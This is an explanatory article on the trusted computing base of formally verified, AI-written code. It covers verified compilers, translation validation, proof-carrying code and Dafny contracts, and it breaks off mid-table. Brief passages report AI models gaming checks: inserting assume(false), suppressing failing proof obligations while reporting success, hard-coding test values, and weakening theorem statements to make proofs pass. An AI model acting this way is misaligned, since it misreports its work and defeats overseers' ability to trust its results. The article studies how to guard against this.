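# Trusted computing base in verified code generation: reviewing a compiler once or checking each generated artefact

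## What has to be trusted when a model writes both the code and its proof?

Formal verification proves, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what it must do. Anyone relying on the proof must still trust the proof checker to work, the compiler to produce machine code with the same meaning as the program in the proof, and the specification to describe what people wanted. These make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything whose fault could make a verified result false without any check detecting it. Verification can shrink the TCB a great deal but cannot eliminate it for software that runs on real machines, as *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) points out before listing its own TCB.

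Until recently, people wrote the program, the specification and the proof. Large language models can now write all three, but a model that writes its own specification is also writing part of the trusted computing base, which someone has to check. One approach is for people to read the model's formal statements for every program. Another is to have a fixed, deterministic program produce those statements instead of the model, so that people review that program once.

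### From access control to proofs

The term "trusted computing base" comes from computer security. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a MITRE Corporation report for a US Department of Defense programme, used it for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. Those mechanisms had to control all user access to data, resist tampering, and be simple enough for someone to demonstrate that they were correct. Nothing else on the machine had to be correct for the security policy to hold. Nibaldi described demonstrating correctness in steps, from a mathematical model of the policy to a formal specification, then to a program, and finally to machine code. A compiler carries out the last step, so how far to trust a compiler has been a question since the term was introduced.

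Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) is often credited with the phrase "trusted computing base". Rushby applied it to an operating system's security kernel together with its "trusted processes", programs such as a print spooler that have permission to break the kernel's rules, and argued that a security guarantee requires verifying the whole combination. The US Department of Defense then built its 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, around the same idea. In those criteria, the base includes all hardware, firmware and software critical to protection, and it should be as simple as its job allows. Designers must also ensure that nothing outside the base needs to be trusted.

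People who verify programs adopted the term and replaced the security policy with a theorem. *Granite* (2026), which proves properties of processor hardware, gives a typical modern list. The processor design is outside the base because a machine-checked proof covers it. The base contains a contract of about 700 lines for the processor's instruction set, models of the memory and the outside world, the small program that checks the proofs, and the printer that writes the finished circuits in a hardware language. Some of these items are software, and the rest are text that a person has to read and agree with. The text causes most of the trouble once a model does the writing.

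### One verification run

Four tools recur in this field. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that tries to prove automatically that the code meets them. Verus does the same job for Rust programs. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which a person or a model builds a proof step by step. Rocq, formerly Coq, is an older proof assistant.

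A function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list is enough to show what goes into a run and what comes out. In Dafny it looks like this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures r in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= r
{
  r := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant r in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= r
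  {
    if a[i] > r { r := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the contract, the part of a specification attached to one function. The precondition (`requires`) is the assumption that the list has at least one element. Under the two postconditions (`ensures`), the function must return a value that occurs in the list and is at least as large as every element. The `invariant` lines are facts that hold each time execution reaches the top of the loop: the counter `i` stays in range, `r` is an element of the list, and `r` is at least as large as every element visited so far. The program, its contract, proofs and other annotations together form one artefact.

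From this text the verifier generates obligations, statements that it must prove before it accepts the code. Write $n$ for the length of the list and $I(i, r)$ for the three invariants taken together. The main obligations are:

- on entry to the loop, $n > 0 \Rightarrow I(1, a[0])$;
- on each pass, $I(i, r) \wedge i < n \Rightarrow I(i+1, \max(r, a[i]))$;
- on exit, $I(i, r) \wedge i \geq n \Rightarrow r \in a \wedge \forall k.\,(0 \leq k < n \Rightarrow a[k] \leq r)$.

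The exit obligation holds because the invariants include $i \leq n$. On exit $i \geq n$, so $i = n$, and what was proved about the visited elements holds for the whole list. The proof must also show that every index lies inside the list and that the loop ends, which it does because $n - i$ shrinks on each pass.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes how Dafny then checks and compiles the annotated program. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, whose tool generates the obligations and passes them to an SMT solver such as Z3, a program that decides whether any values can make a formula true. The solver looks for a counterexample, here a list and values of `i` and `r` that satisfy the left side of an obligation and break the right. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the obligation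 holds. The Dafny compiler, a separate translator, turns the program into C# or another ordinary language so that it can run. The running program does not use the contract or the invariants.

Verus also relies on Z3. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) identifies the weak point as the solver's "unsatisfiable" result, which gives the user nothing to check, whereas a counterexample can be printed as values that anyone can check. Relying on an "unsatisfiable" result therefore means trusting both the solver and the translation into its input, which are two large and fast-changing bodies of code.

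In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the end product is an explicit proof, and a small program inside the assistant, the proof kernel, checks every step of it. The trusted computing base can therefore exclude whatever found the proof, including a language model. seL4 is an operating system kernel with a correctness proof in the assistant Isabelle/HOL, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* accordingly needs to assume only one thing about the prover, that it has checked this particular proof correctly.

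### Proof hints and trusted statements

The contract and the invariants in `Largest` look alike on the page, and a model can write both. Mistakes in them have opposite effects.

Suppose the model writes the invariant `a[k] < r` instead of `a[k] <= r`. The entry obligation becomes `a[0] < a[0]`, which is false, so the verifier rejects the program. If the model omits the invariant, the exit obligation can't be proved because it lacks a premise it needs. Even `invariant false` is rejected, because although anything follows from it and the later obligations become trivial, the verifier must first prove it on entry. In each case the mistake wastes time by making a correct program fail to verify, but it doesn't let an incorrect program through. An annotation with this property is a proof hint, and nobody has to read it because the verifier checks it.

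If the model leaves out `ensures r in a`, the original code still verifies, but so does a version with the extra line `r := r + 1` at the end, which returns 9 for the list 3, 8, 5. If the other postcondition is missing instead, a body that returns the first element passes. If the precondition becomes `|a| == 1`, returning the first element satisfies both postconditions, but the function is useless for any longer list. The verifier correctly reports success in each case because every obligation holds. It takes these annotations as given, so they have to be trusted, and an error in one of them can let incorrect code pass.

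Besides the contract, any fact that the verifier accepts without proof has to be trusted. Verifiers allow such facts because real programs call unverified code. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the main ways to introduce them in Rust programs: `assume` statements, axioms, and functions whose descriptions the tool accepts without examining their bodies. Writing `assume(false)` near the top of a function makes everything after it provable. Philipp cites two cases of models misusing assumptions. In an academic project, a model learned to game the verifier with that line, and in an industrial one, a coding agent used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success.

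Assumptions of this sort are easy to find because a script can search for their keywords. Philipp's tools compare every such bypass in the code with a written list of permitted ones and fail on any difference. However, no script can check whether a contract specifies what its users wanted.

Not every contract has to be trusted, though. If `Largest` is a helper inside a larger verified program, the verifier checks that its body satisfies the postconditions, and the callers' proofs can rely only on those postconditions for what the helper does. If the helper's contract omits `r in a`, a caller that depends on it no longer verifies. The helper's contract therefore serves as a proof hint, and someone needs to review only the outermost contract, which defines success for the whole program. The same holds in *Granite*, where the trusted base includes the top layer of specification but not the intermediate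 ones.

A larger example comes from *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) by de Moura, who leads the development of Lean. His colleague Kim Morrison had a general-purpose model, Claude, convert the compression library zlib to Lean and prove that, for every input smaller than one gibibyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The model added the size limit to get the proof through, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The proof is valid, but the kernel checks only the proof, so anyone with a larger file has to notice the limit themselves. The theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The evidence that this code behaves like zlib comes from the library's existing tests, which Morrison's version passed.

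### Who reads what

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) have a person review the contract of each artefact. The model rewrites a published algorithm as pseudocode and drafts the contract, and the person checks both. The contract is then locked, along with every definition it depends on, because changing a definition could weaken the contract without changing its text. After that, the model writes the invariants and proofs, under automatic checks that forbid assumptions and axioms. Wesselink et al. applied the workflow to 37 hard algorithms, mostly on graphs, and finished many of them within hours to a few days.

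Producing the annotations is no longer the hard part, at least for programs of modest size. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and tests but no annotations. A combination of two models produced correct contracts, invariants and proof helpers for 98.2% of the programs within eight rounds of repair, and the assertions in the tests helped check the contracts. But each new artefact still adds to what a person has to read.

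*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) has a translator, rather than the model, write the contract. In the paper's version of the same example, a person writes five short lines giving the function's name and type, the condition that the list is non-empty, and the requirements that the result be in the list and that no element exceed it. The translator, a conventional program with no language model in it, turns those lines into Dafny definitions and obligations with blanks for the code and proofs. The model fills in the blanks and cannot change the statements around them. Anyone relying on the result must then trust the five lines, the translator and the underlying Dafny tools.

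A fixed translator removes the need for a model to write the contract, but a person must still state what the program is for, and the translator will carry any mistake in that statement into the contract. HAMR, a toolchain for embedded systems, translates contracts from its own language, GUMBO, into Verus contracts. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts* warns users that a wrong contract verifies just as cleanly as a right one.

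De Moura's case rests on the volume of generated code, since the choice between the approaches would hardly matter for a handful of programs. In February 2026, he wrote that Google and Microsoft both reported that AI generated 25–30% of their new code, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer expected 95% by 2030. People were already giving up on reading this code. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepted every change a model proposed without looking at the differences. Careful human reading was never a strong defence, since the Heartbleed bug in the OpenSSL library survived two years of code review. In November, Philipp started from the premise that agents produce code faster than people can review it. He proposes that people read the specifications but not the generated code or proofs.

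Whether that saves enough work depends on how long the specifications are, and sources disagree about this. De Moura, who has an interest in the success of proof tools, argues that a specification is easier to write than an optimised implementation, partly because a slow and obviously correct program can serve as the specification of a fast one. *The Specification Spectrum* takes the opposite view for messy business software, where a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application. Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of software. The contract of `Largest` is three lines and the code is not much longer, so for small functions, reading the contract takes about as much work as reading the code.

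### Reading a compiler, testing it, proving it correct

Reviewing a compiler or other translator once can mean several things, and people who say "we reviewed the compiler" do not always say which one they mean.

We may trust a program because someone has read it. That works for very small programs, and De Moura wants a proof kernel of a few thousand lines so that a person can audit all of it. It works much less well for programs like the 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks.

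A tool may be trusted because someone has tested it. The Anthropic compiler builds Linux and several large databases, which is a demanding test, yet de Moura reports that it also hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Long use by many people is better evidence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks generated C code for safety monitors and relies on Clang, a widely used compiler, to process that code. The developers accept the risk because Clang is well tested and their generated code uses only a simple part of C, but Clang remains in their trusted computing base. Tool qualification is related to testing but more disciplined. It is the formal evidence that safety standards require before engineers may use a tool's output without verifying it separately. A qualified tool also remains in the trusted computing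 base.

Alternatively, the compiler may be verified, meaning that it comes with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. Replacing Clang with CompCert, a verified C compiler, would remove the compiler from that project's trusted base. The proof adds smaller things to trust, chiefly the kernel that checked it and the formal definitions of the source and target languages.

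One project can contain both proved and unproved translators. The compiler for Pancake, a language for device drivers, has a correctness proof. The translator that turns Pancake programs into obligations for a separate verifier did not have one in 2025, so an error in it could let the verifier prove a property that the driver does not have. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that neither Dafny's compiler nor its verifier is proved correct, and that earlier work found soundness bugs in both. They built verified replacements for a subset of the language. Wesselink and colleagues and Henniger and colleagues both used the ordinary Dafny verifier, so a fault in it could undermine a contract that a person had read line by line as easily as one that a translator had produced.

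## How does a guarantee given once differ from a check on every output?

A proof about a compiler covers every program the compiler will ever translate, while a check on one output covers only that output. The check is usually much easier to build because it deals with one finished result instead of everything the compiler might do. Compiler researchers worked out how the two relate long before language models wrote code, and the clearest definitions come from the CompCert project.

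### What a correct output preserves

The source program is $S$ and the compiled program is $C$. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy defines a behaviour $B$ as what someone outside the program could observe. It consists of every input and output operation the program performs, and whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. $S \Downarrow B$ means that $S$ can run with behaviour $B$.

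The obvious requirement is that $S$ and $C$ have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy rejects it as too strong. The C language leaves the order of evaluation open in some expressions, so a compiler has to pick one order, and its output then has fewer behaviours than the source. An optimiser may also delete a division whose result nothing uses. If the divisor happened to be zero, the source goes wrong and the output doesn't. The usable definition allows for both cases:

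$$S \text{ safe} \implies (\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B)$$

A source program $S$ is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. We write $S \approx C$ when, provided $S$ is safe, $S$ could also have done whatever the compiled program $C$ does. This guarantees nothing about $C$ if $S$ is unsafe, so even with a perfect compiler, someone must verify the source first.

People who verify software mostly care whether it meets a specification, which here is a condition $Spec$ on behaviours. $C \models Spec$ means that $C$ is safe and all its behaviours satisfy $Spec$. If $S \approx C$, then $C$ meets every specification that $S$ meets, so a single proof of preservation covers them all.

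A compiler could also preserve one specification without preserving behaviour. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program specified to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11, the compiled code still meets the specification. This weaker property gives the compiler more freedom, but a change to the specification can mean redoing the proof.

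### Proving the compiler

Leroy models a compiler as a function $Comp$ that returns either $\mathsf{OK}(C)$ or an error. It counts as a verified compiler if it comes with a formal proof that

$$\forall S, C,\quad Comp(S) = \mathsf{OK}(C) \implies S \approx C$$

When a compiler is proved correct once, its developers discover a fault while writing the proof, because they cannot prove one of the steps. Users must still trust the proof kernel, the language definitions and any unproved code around the proved core. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines this unproved code in detail.

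McCarthy and Painter (1967) gave the first proof of this kind in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. Their compiler handles expressions built from constants, variables and addition, and its target machine has one accumulator and four instructions, none of them a jump. Their example, $(x + 3) + (x + (y + 2))$, compiles to 13 instructions. They proved that running the compiled code leaves the value of the expression in the accumulator and changes no other register except those set aside for temporary use. The proof is by induction, showing that the claim holds for constants and variables, and that it holds for a sum if it holds for both halves. They wrote the proof on paper, but their stated aim was to have computers check such proofs one day. According to Leroy, a machine-checked version followed in 1972.

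McCarthy and Painter's compiler produces code for every expression in its language. Leroy's definition does not require that. A compiler that returned an error for every program would satisfy the formula, and Leroy calls such a compiler verified, "although useless". The formula expresses soundness, which means that the compiler never silently produces wrong code. Totality, the property that the compiler succeeds on every legitimate program, is a different statement:

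$$\forall S \in L,\; \exists C,\quad Comp(S) = \mathsf{OK}(C)$$

where $L$ is the set of programs it ought to handle. Leroy leaves totality to testing, since a compiler that refuses a program causes inconvenience but no false confidence.

### Checking the output instead

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), objected that even a minor revision to a compiler means redoing its proof, so a proof tends to freeze the design. They proposed leaving the compiler unproved and following each run with a check that the output implements the input.

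Pnueli and colleagues worked with a compiler that translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One of their examples reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. Each step of the SIGNAL program takes several C instructions, and partway through them the C variables don't match anything in the source. The validator therefore compares the two programs only at one chosen line of the C loop, where the variables have their final values for that step. An analyser searches for a proof that the programs agree there. If it finds one, it passes the proof to a separate checker, which is so simple that a person could almost verify the checker by reading it. Otherwise, the analyser produces a counterexample, a run on which the C code behaves differently from the source.

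Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, which was in everyday use. Necula's tool compared the program before and after each compiler pass and used a few heuristics to infer what the optimiser had done, without help from the optimiser.

A validator is a program too, and it may be wrong. Without a proof it belongs to the trusted computing base. A verified validator comes with a proof that

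$$\forall S, C,\quad Validate(S, C) = \mathsf{true} \implies S \approx C$$

Leroy then wraps an arbitrary compiler $Comp$ in the validator. The wrapped compiler $Comp'(S)$ returns $\mathsf{OK}(C)$ if $Comp(S) = \mathsf{OK}(C)$ and $Validate(S, C) = \mathsf{true}$, and an error otherwise. $Comp'$ is a verified compiler in the full sense, because if it returns $C$, then the validator accepted the pair, so $S \approx C$. This proof doesn't depend on $Comp$, so it still holds if $Comp$ has bugs or changes.

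Checking each output is worthwhile when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. In *Formal verification of translation validators*, Tristan and Leroy (2008) proved two validators correct for optimisations that reorder instructions. CompCert uses both methods. It can do so because a sequence of passes preserves the program's meaning if every pass does, so each pass can use whichever method suits it.

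Register allocation shows how a mixed pass works. The compiler must fit an unlimited number of temporary variables into a few processor registers, and two variables in use at the same time cannot share one. This is a graph-colouring problem. Leroy used a known heuristic for it, which is hard to prove correct and runs as unproved code. A small proved checker then confirms that conflicting variables have different locations, that no variable occupies a register it must avoid, and that integers and floating-point numbers are in the right kind of register. If any condition fails, compilation stops.

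### Why a sound validator can refuse good code

No validator that always returns an answer can accept every correct pair and reject every incorrect one, because $S \approx C$ is undecidable in general. A validator has to answer "false" whenever it cannot establish the relation, so it will reject some correct code. The soundness proof rules out wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections.

In *A simple, verified validator for software pipelining*, Tristan and Leroy (2010) call their algorithm for checking this loop optimisation "provably sound". They also say that it "appears to be complete" for most versions of the optimisation, which is an observation rather than a theorem.

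Proving totality for the wrapped compiler $Comp'$ would mean showing that, for every program in $L$, $Comp$ returns some output and the validator accepts it. Because the validator accepts only correct outputs, this would also prove that $Comp$ is correct on all of $L$, which is the work that validation was meant to avoid. In practice, developers run the compiler on many programs and improve the validator when it rejects an output it should accept.

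A checker can still reject correct results when a model does the programming. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) describes a coding agent that built three optimisations for Axon, a compiler written by an agent. It built each one twice, once with a proof and once with a check on each run. The checker, which was itself proved sound, at first rejected some correct results because its rules for simplifying expressions were too weak. The agent had to extend the rules and update the checker's proof.

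A verified compiler can also reject programs, for instance those that exceed its capacity. A validator's rejection is harder to interpret, because either the compiler compiled the program incorrectly or the validator was too weak to verify a correct step. If the tool can produce a counterexample, it shows that the compiler was at fault.

### Certificates and proof-carrying code

A validator that receives only $S$ and $C$ has to reconstruct the argument that the output is correct. The compiler often had the information for that argument when it made the change, and it can pass this information to the validator as a certificate.

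Certificates first came into use for a different problem, that of running code from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had an operating system kernel publish a safety policy and accept outside programs only with a formal proof that they obeyed it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), developed the method in general. The code consumer fixes the policy. The producer, whom the consumer does not trust, compiles the program and builds the proof. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the program as often as it likes without further checks. For a fixed policy $Spec$ and a proof $\pi$, a sound checker satisfies

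$$\forall C, \pi,\quad Check(Spec, C, \pi) = \mathsf{true} \implies C \models Spec$$

Necula divided the work of writing the annotations between the producer and the consumer. In the main example, the producer supplies a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the routine to follow the way a particular ML compiler lays out data in memory. The consumer supplies the precondition (one register holds a list of the right type) and the postcondition (the routine returns an integer), and the producer supplies the loop invariant with the code. Both sides then run the same procedure to compute the statement that needs proof. The producer proves that statement, and the consumer checks that the proof establishes it. A bad invariant only makes the proof fail, so the invariant serves as a proof hint.

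If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check normally fails. Necula points out that in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. It may no longer add up the list, though, because obeying a safety policy is a much weaker property than $S \approx C$, and a program that did nothing could satisfy many policies.

In *Credible Compilation*, Rinard (1999) applied certificates to the stronger property that the output implements the source program. On each run, the compiler produces a proof of this property, and a simple checker checks the proof against the source and the output. If the check fails, the user knows only that the compilation is unverified. Rinard expected this to make buggy compilers practical to use, and to let large groups of people who do not trust one another work on the same compiler.

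The table compares the schemes. All of them also rely on the formal definitions of the languages involved.

| Scheme | Proved in advance | Left to trust | When a compiler fault appears | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every output preserves its source | Proof kernel | While developers write the proof | The proof cannot be finished |
| Validation, validator unproved | Nothing | Validator | On the first program that triggers it | The validator rejects the output, perhaps with a counterexample |
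| Validation, validator proved | Every accepted output preserves its source | Proof kernel | On the first program that triggers it | The validator rejects the output, which may have been correct |
| Proof-carrying code | Nothing, or that the checker is sound | Checker (or the kernel behind its proof) and the policy | On the first program that triggers it | The consumer refuses to run the code |
| Credible compilation | Nothing, or that the checker is sound | Checker (or the kernel behind its proof) | On the first program that triggers it | The compilation counts as unverified |

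In theory, a verified compiler can also issue certificates. Leroy describes attaching the compiler's general correctness proof to each output, together with a proof that the source meets its specification. The certificate would be huge because the general proof covers every other program as well.

### Constant folding, proved once and checked each time

Constant folding is an optimisation that does arithmetic at compile time, so that $(1 + 2) \times X$ becomes $3 \times X$. Software Foundations' *Program Equivalence*, a textbook chapter, defines it as a function $fold$ and proves it correct for every expression. Numbers and variables stay as they are. For a sum, the function folds both halves. If both come out as numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$, it returns the number $n_1 + n_2$, and otherwise it returns the sum of the folded halves. Subtraction and multiplication work the same way. Writing $st$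 for a state, which gives each variable a value, the theorem is

$$\forall a, st,\quad value(a, st) = value(fold(a), st)$$

The proof is an induction much like McCarthy and Painter's. If the programmer had written $n_1 + n_2 + 1$ by mistake, the case for sums would require $n_1 + n_2 = n_1 + n_2 + 1$. The proof would fail there, and the programmer would find the bug before anyone compiled a program.

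A validator can instead check each run of an optimiser that nobody has proved anything about. It accepts the output $a'$ for the input $a$ only if $fold(a)$ and $fold(a')$ are the same expression. This check is sound because, by the theorem, $a$ has the same value as $fold(a)$ and $a'$ has the same value as $fold(a')$. For the input $(1 + 2) \times X$, the validator accepts $3 \times X$ and rejects $4 \times X$, but it can catch that error only when someone compiles a program containing such an expression.

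The validator also rejects some correct optimisations. Suppose the optimiser correctly simplifies $X - ((0 \times 6) + Y)$ to $X - Y$. Because $fold$ does not remove additions of zero, it turns the original into $X - (0 + Y)$, which does not match $X - Y$. For the validator to accept this optimisation, someone would have to add a rule for zero to $fold$ and extend the proof.

Rinard's example of a certificate involves a loop. The program sets $x$ to 1 and $y$ to 2, and then, for as long as $i < 24$, it replaces $i$ by $i + x + y$ and sets $g$ to $2i$. The compiler changes $i + x + y$ to $i + 3$. Nothing in that expression shows that $x + y$ is 3, since the reason lies elsewhere in the program. The certificate supplies it in two parts:

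- Just before the changed line, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$ always hold. The line that sets $y$ establishes this, and nothing in the loop alters either variable.
- At matching points in the loop, $i$ and $g$ have the same values in the old and new programs. If the two values of $i$ agree before the changed line, they agree after it, because $i + x + y = i + 3$ there.

Therefore $g$, the only variable visible from outside, has the same final value in both programs. The checker can go through these steps without knowing how the compiler found them. Rinard says explicitly that the goal is to justify this one change to this one program, not to show that the compiler is always right.

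A compiler whose output is checked on every run can even use a rule that is false in general. The textbook considers two assignments in a row, $X := a_1$ and then $Y := a_2$, and asks whether $X$ can be replaced by $a_1$ inside $a_2$. For $X := 42 + 53;\ Y := Y + X$ the replacement is harmless. For $X := X + 1;\ Y := X$ it produces $X := X + 1;\ Y := X + 1$, and if both variables start at zero, $Y$ ends up as 2 instead of 1. The textbook proves the rule false, so a verified compiler would have to restrict it to cases where $X$ does not occur in $a_1$. With a sound validator, a compiler could apply the unrestricted rule everywhere and lose only the outputs that fail the check.

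### The model as an untrusted producer

Nobody has proved that every program a language model writes is correct, so the model takes the place of $Comp$ inside Leroy's wrapper, or of Necula's untrusted producer. The model may return different code for the same request, but the soundness argument does not depend on how $C$ was produced. How close the model comes to totality has to be measured, and the success rate that Faria and colleagues reported for Dafny programs is an estimate of this.

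The comparison with compilers fails when the request is in English, because $S$ then has no formally defined behaviours and $S \approx C$ has no meaning. Where the source is itself a program, as in Morrison's conversion of zlib to Lean, a validator could in principle compare the two versions. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, likewise checks model-written translators against the meaning of both languages. For most generated code, the only possible check is whether $C \models Spec$, as in proof-carrying code.

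Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, made that connection directly and called their proposal proof-carrying code completions. The user picks a safety property once from a list, for example that no file path contains "..", and can reuse it for any number of requests. All dangerous operations, such as opening or writing a file, have to go through a fixed set of functions. A generator adds preconditions to those functions to enforce the chosen property, and the model must write code that Dafny can prove satisfies them. If the preconditions are too weak, verified code can still break the property, so the generator has to be correct. The prototype had no generator, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand.

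Kamran and colleagues tried the arrangement on a function that appends a file name to a fixed folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python version let a name such as `../../etc/passwd` lead out of the folder. Its Dafny version passed verification on the first attempt, but GPT-4 had also written the function's preconditions, which make the caller responsible for supplying a safe name. If those preconditions had contradicted each other, no call could have satisfied them, and Dafny would have accepted any function body. The researchers therefore tested for a contradiction and inspected the output by hand. The result is evidence that the arrangement can work, but one simple task doesn't show that it usually does. It also shows how easily the model can end up writing part of the specification its code is checked against.

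In Necula's formula, the consumer chooses $Spec$ before seeing the code. If the model returns the code, the proof and $Spec$ together, the formula is still true, but the model can satisfy it with a specification that every program meets. `Largest` with its postconditions deleted is a small example. In Wesselink and colleagues' workflow, a person fixes $Spec$ for each program. In Henniger and colleagues' system, $Spec$ is $T(R)$, the output of the translator $T$ on a person's short text $R$, and the model must prove $C \models T(R)$. That makes $T$ a compiler whose output is a specification, and a fault in it produces a wrong $Spec$ that the model may then satisfy. Leroy's definitions apply to $T$ as to any compiler, provided that someone has first given the language of $R$ a formal meaning to preserve.

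## Which model-written annotations does a person have to read?

Someone reviewing a model's work program by program can skip the proof hints and read only the trusted statements. The table groups common annotations by what happens if one is wrong.

| Annotation | What happens if it is wrong | Needs a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | The verifier cannot prove it, or cannot prove what depends on it | No |
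| Assertion | The verifier cannot prove it | No |
| Termination measure | The verifier cannot prove that it shrinks | No |
| Contract of an internal function | The proof of its body or of a caller fails | No |
| Outermost contract | Code that does the wrong thing can pass | Yes |
| Definition that the outermost contract uses | Code that does the wrong thing can pass | Yes |
| Assumption or axiom | Anything that follows from it counts as proved | Yes |
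| Contract on external code | Proofs rely on behaviour the external code may not have | Yes |

In Dafny and Verus, `assert P` and `assume P` both let later steps of a proof use the fact $P$, but only `assert` makes the verifier prove it first. Changing `assert` to `assume` therefore turns a proof hint into a trusted statement.

A termination measure is a quantity that shrinks on every pass of a loop and cannot shrink forever, such as $n - i$ in `Largest`. If the model writes $i$ instead, the verifier rejects the program because $i$ grows. Dafny also accepts `decreases *`, which turns off the termination check. A reviewer should look for this annotation, because a loop that never ends satisfies any postcondition by never returning a result.

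A person has to read contracts on external code because the verifier cannot examine that code. *Vx* (Kumar, 2026) describes a young research language whose compiler checks contracts with Z3. One sample program calls a C function, `c_buffer`, whose contract specifies that it returns a pointer to $n$ valid elements. The compiler accepts this contract without proof. If the function returned a shorter buffer, the program could read past the end of it.

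Definitions are easy to overlook. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications for models to implement and prove. One is for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. Its postcondition requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the values of the inputs, and a separate definition gives the rule for computing a value from digits. Under that rule the first digit is the least significant, the reverse of ordinary notation. The correct answer to 01 plus 01 is therefore 001, which a reader who skipped the definition would read as 1 + 1 = 1.

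### Why callers check internal contracts

An internal contract can serve as a proof hint because the verifier must prove each clause on one side of the call and can assume it on the other. In Vx, the compiler must prove a function's precondition at every call and its postcondition at every return. Dafny and Verus follow the same rule.

Suppose a verified weather program calls `Largest` on a week of temperatures. If the precondition of `Largest` is `|a| == 1`, the call fails to verify because the list has seven elements. If the precondition is missing, the body fails to verify because it reads `a[0]` from a list that may be empty. If the postcondition is too weak, the caller lacks a fact it needs, and if it is too strong, the body's proof fails. Kumar gives the example of a function that returns `x + 1`, with a contract requiring the result to be greater than `x`. This postcondition looks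 right but is too strong, because adding one to the largest 32-bit integer wraps around to a negative number. Z3 finds this counterexample, and the compiler rejects the function.

A weak internal contract can pass verification if no caller's proof depends on the missing part. This does no harm, because the proof of the outermost contract doesn't depend on it either.

Only people, tests or unverified programs call the outermost function, so nothing proves that its precondition holds, and no later proof depends on its postcondition. The verifier still checks the body, so it catches a precondition that is too weak or a postcondition that is too strong, but not a precondition that excludes inputs people care about or a postcondition that allows wrong answers.

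### Three faulty contracts for `Largest`

A contract can be too weak. For example, without `ensures r in a`, the contract for `Largest` is satisfied by a program that returns 9 for the list 3, 8, 5.

A contract can also be vacuous, which means that no input satisfies its precondition. This can happen through an ordinary slip. Suppose the model tries to add the condition that all elements are different:

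```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a|
             ==> a[i] != a[j]
  ensures r in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= r
{
  r := a[0] + 1;
}
```

The model's condition omits the requirement that `i` and `j` differ. When both are 0, it becomes `a[0] != a[0]`, which is false for every non-empty list. Because of this contradiction, the verifier accepts even a body that doesn't look for the largest element. Both postconditions are correct, so a reviewer who concentrates on them will see nothing wrong.

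Finally, a contract can be precise and still not describe what the user wanted. Suppose the list holds deviations from a target and the user wants the largest in either direction. For the list −9, 3, 5, that is −9, but the original contract of `Largest` requires 5.

Tools can help with the first two faults. Finding an input that satisfies the precondition shows that the contract isn't vacuous, and finding two different outputs that satisfy the postcondition for the same input suggests that it is weak. (Djinnlang requires every specification to fix a single output.) Neither test helps with the deviations, since the contract accepts every non-empty list and allows exactly one answer for each. A person has to compare the contract with what the user meant.

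A model that can edit the contract may weaken it to make a proof succeed, as agents did with theorem statements while building the Axon compiler. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by giving the model a fixed specification and letting it fill in only the code and proofs, but someone still has to write a good specification first.

### How often models write the right contract

Several benchmarks measure how well models turn an English description into a contract, but they use "sound" and "complete" in conflicting ways, so their results need careful reading. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a precondition sound if it accepts only valid inputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls it sound if it accepts all valid inputs, because a program must then handle all of them. The two papers use the terms the same way for postconditions. The table applies both usages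 to a function that finds the first position of a number `k` in a sorted list, or returns −1 if `k` is absent. The four faults in the table are examples from *Verus-SpecGym*.

| Fault | Effect on verification | Agarwal and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
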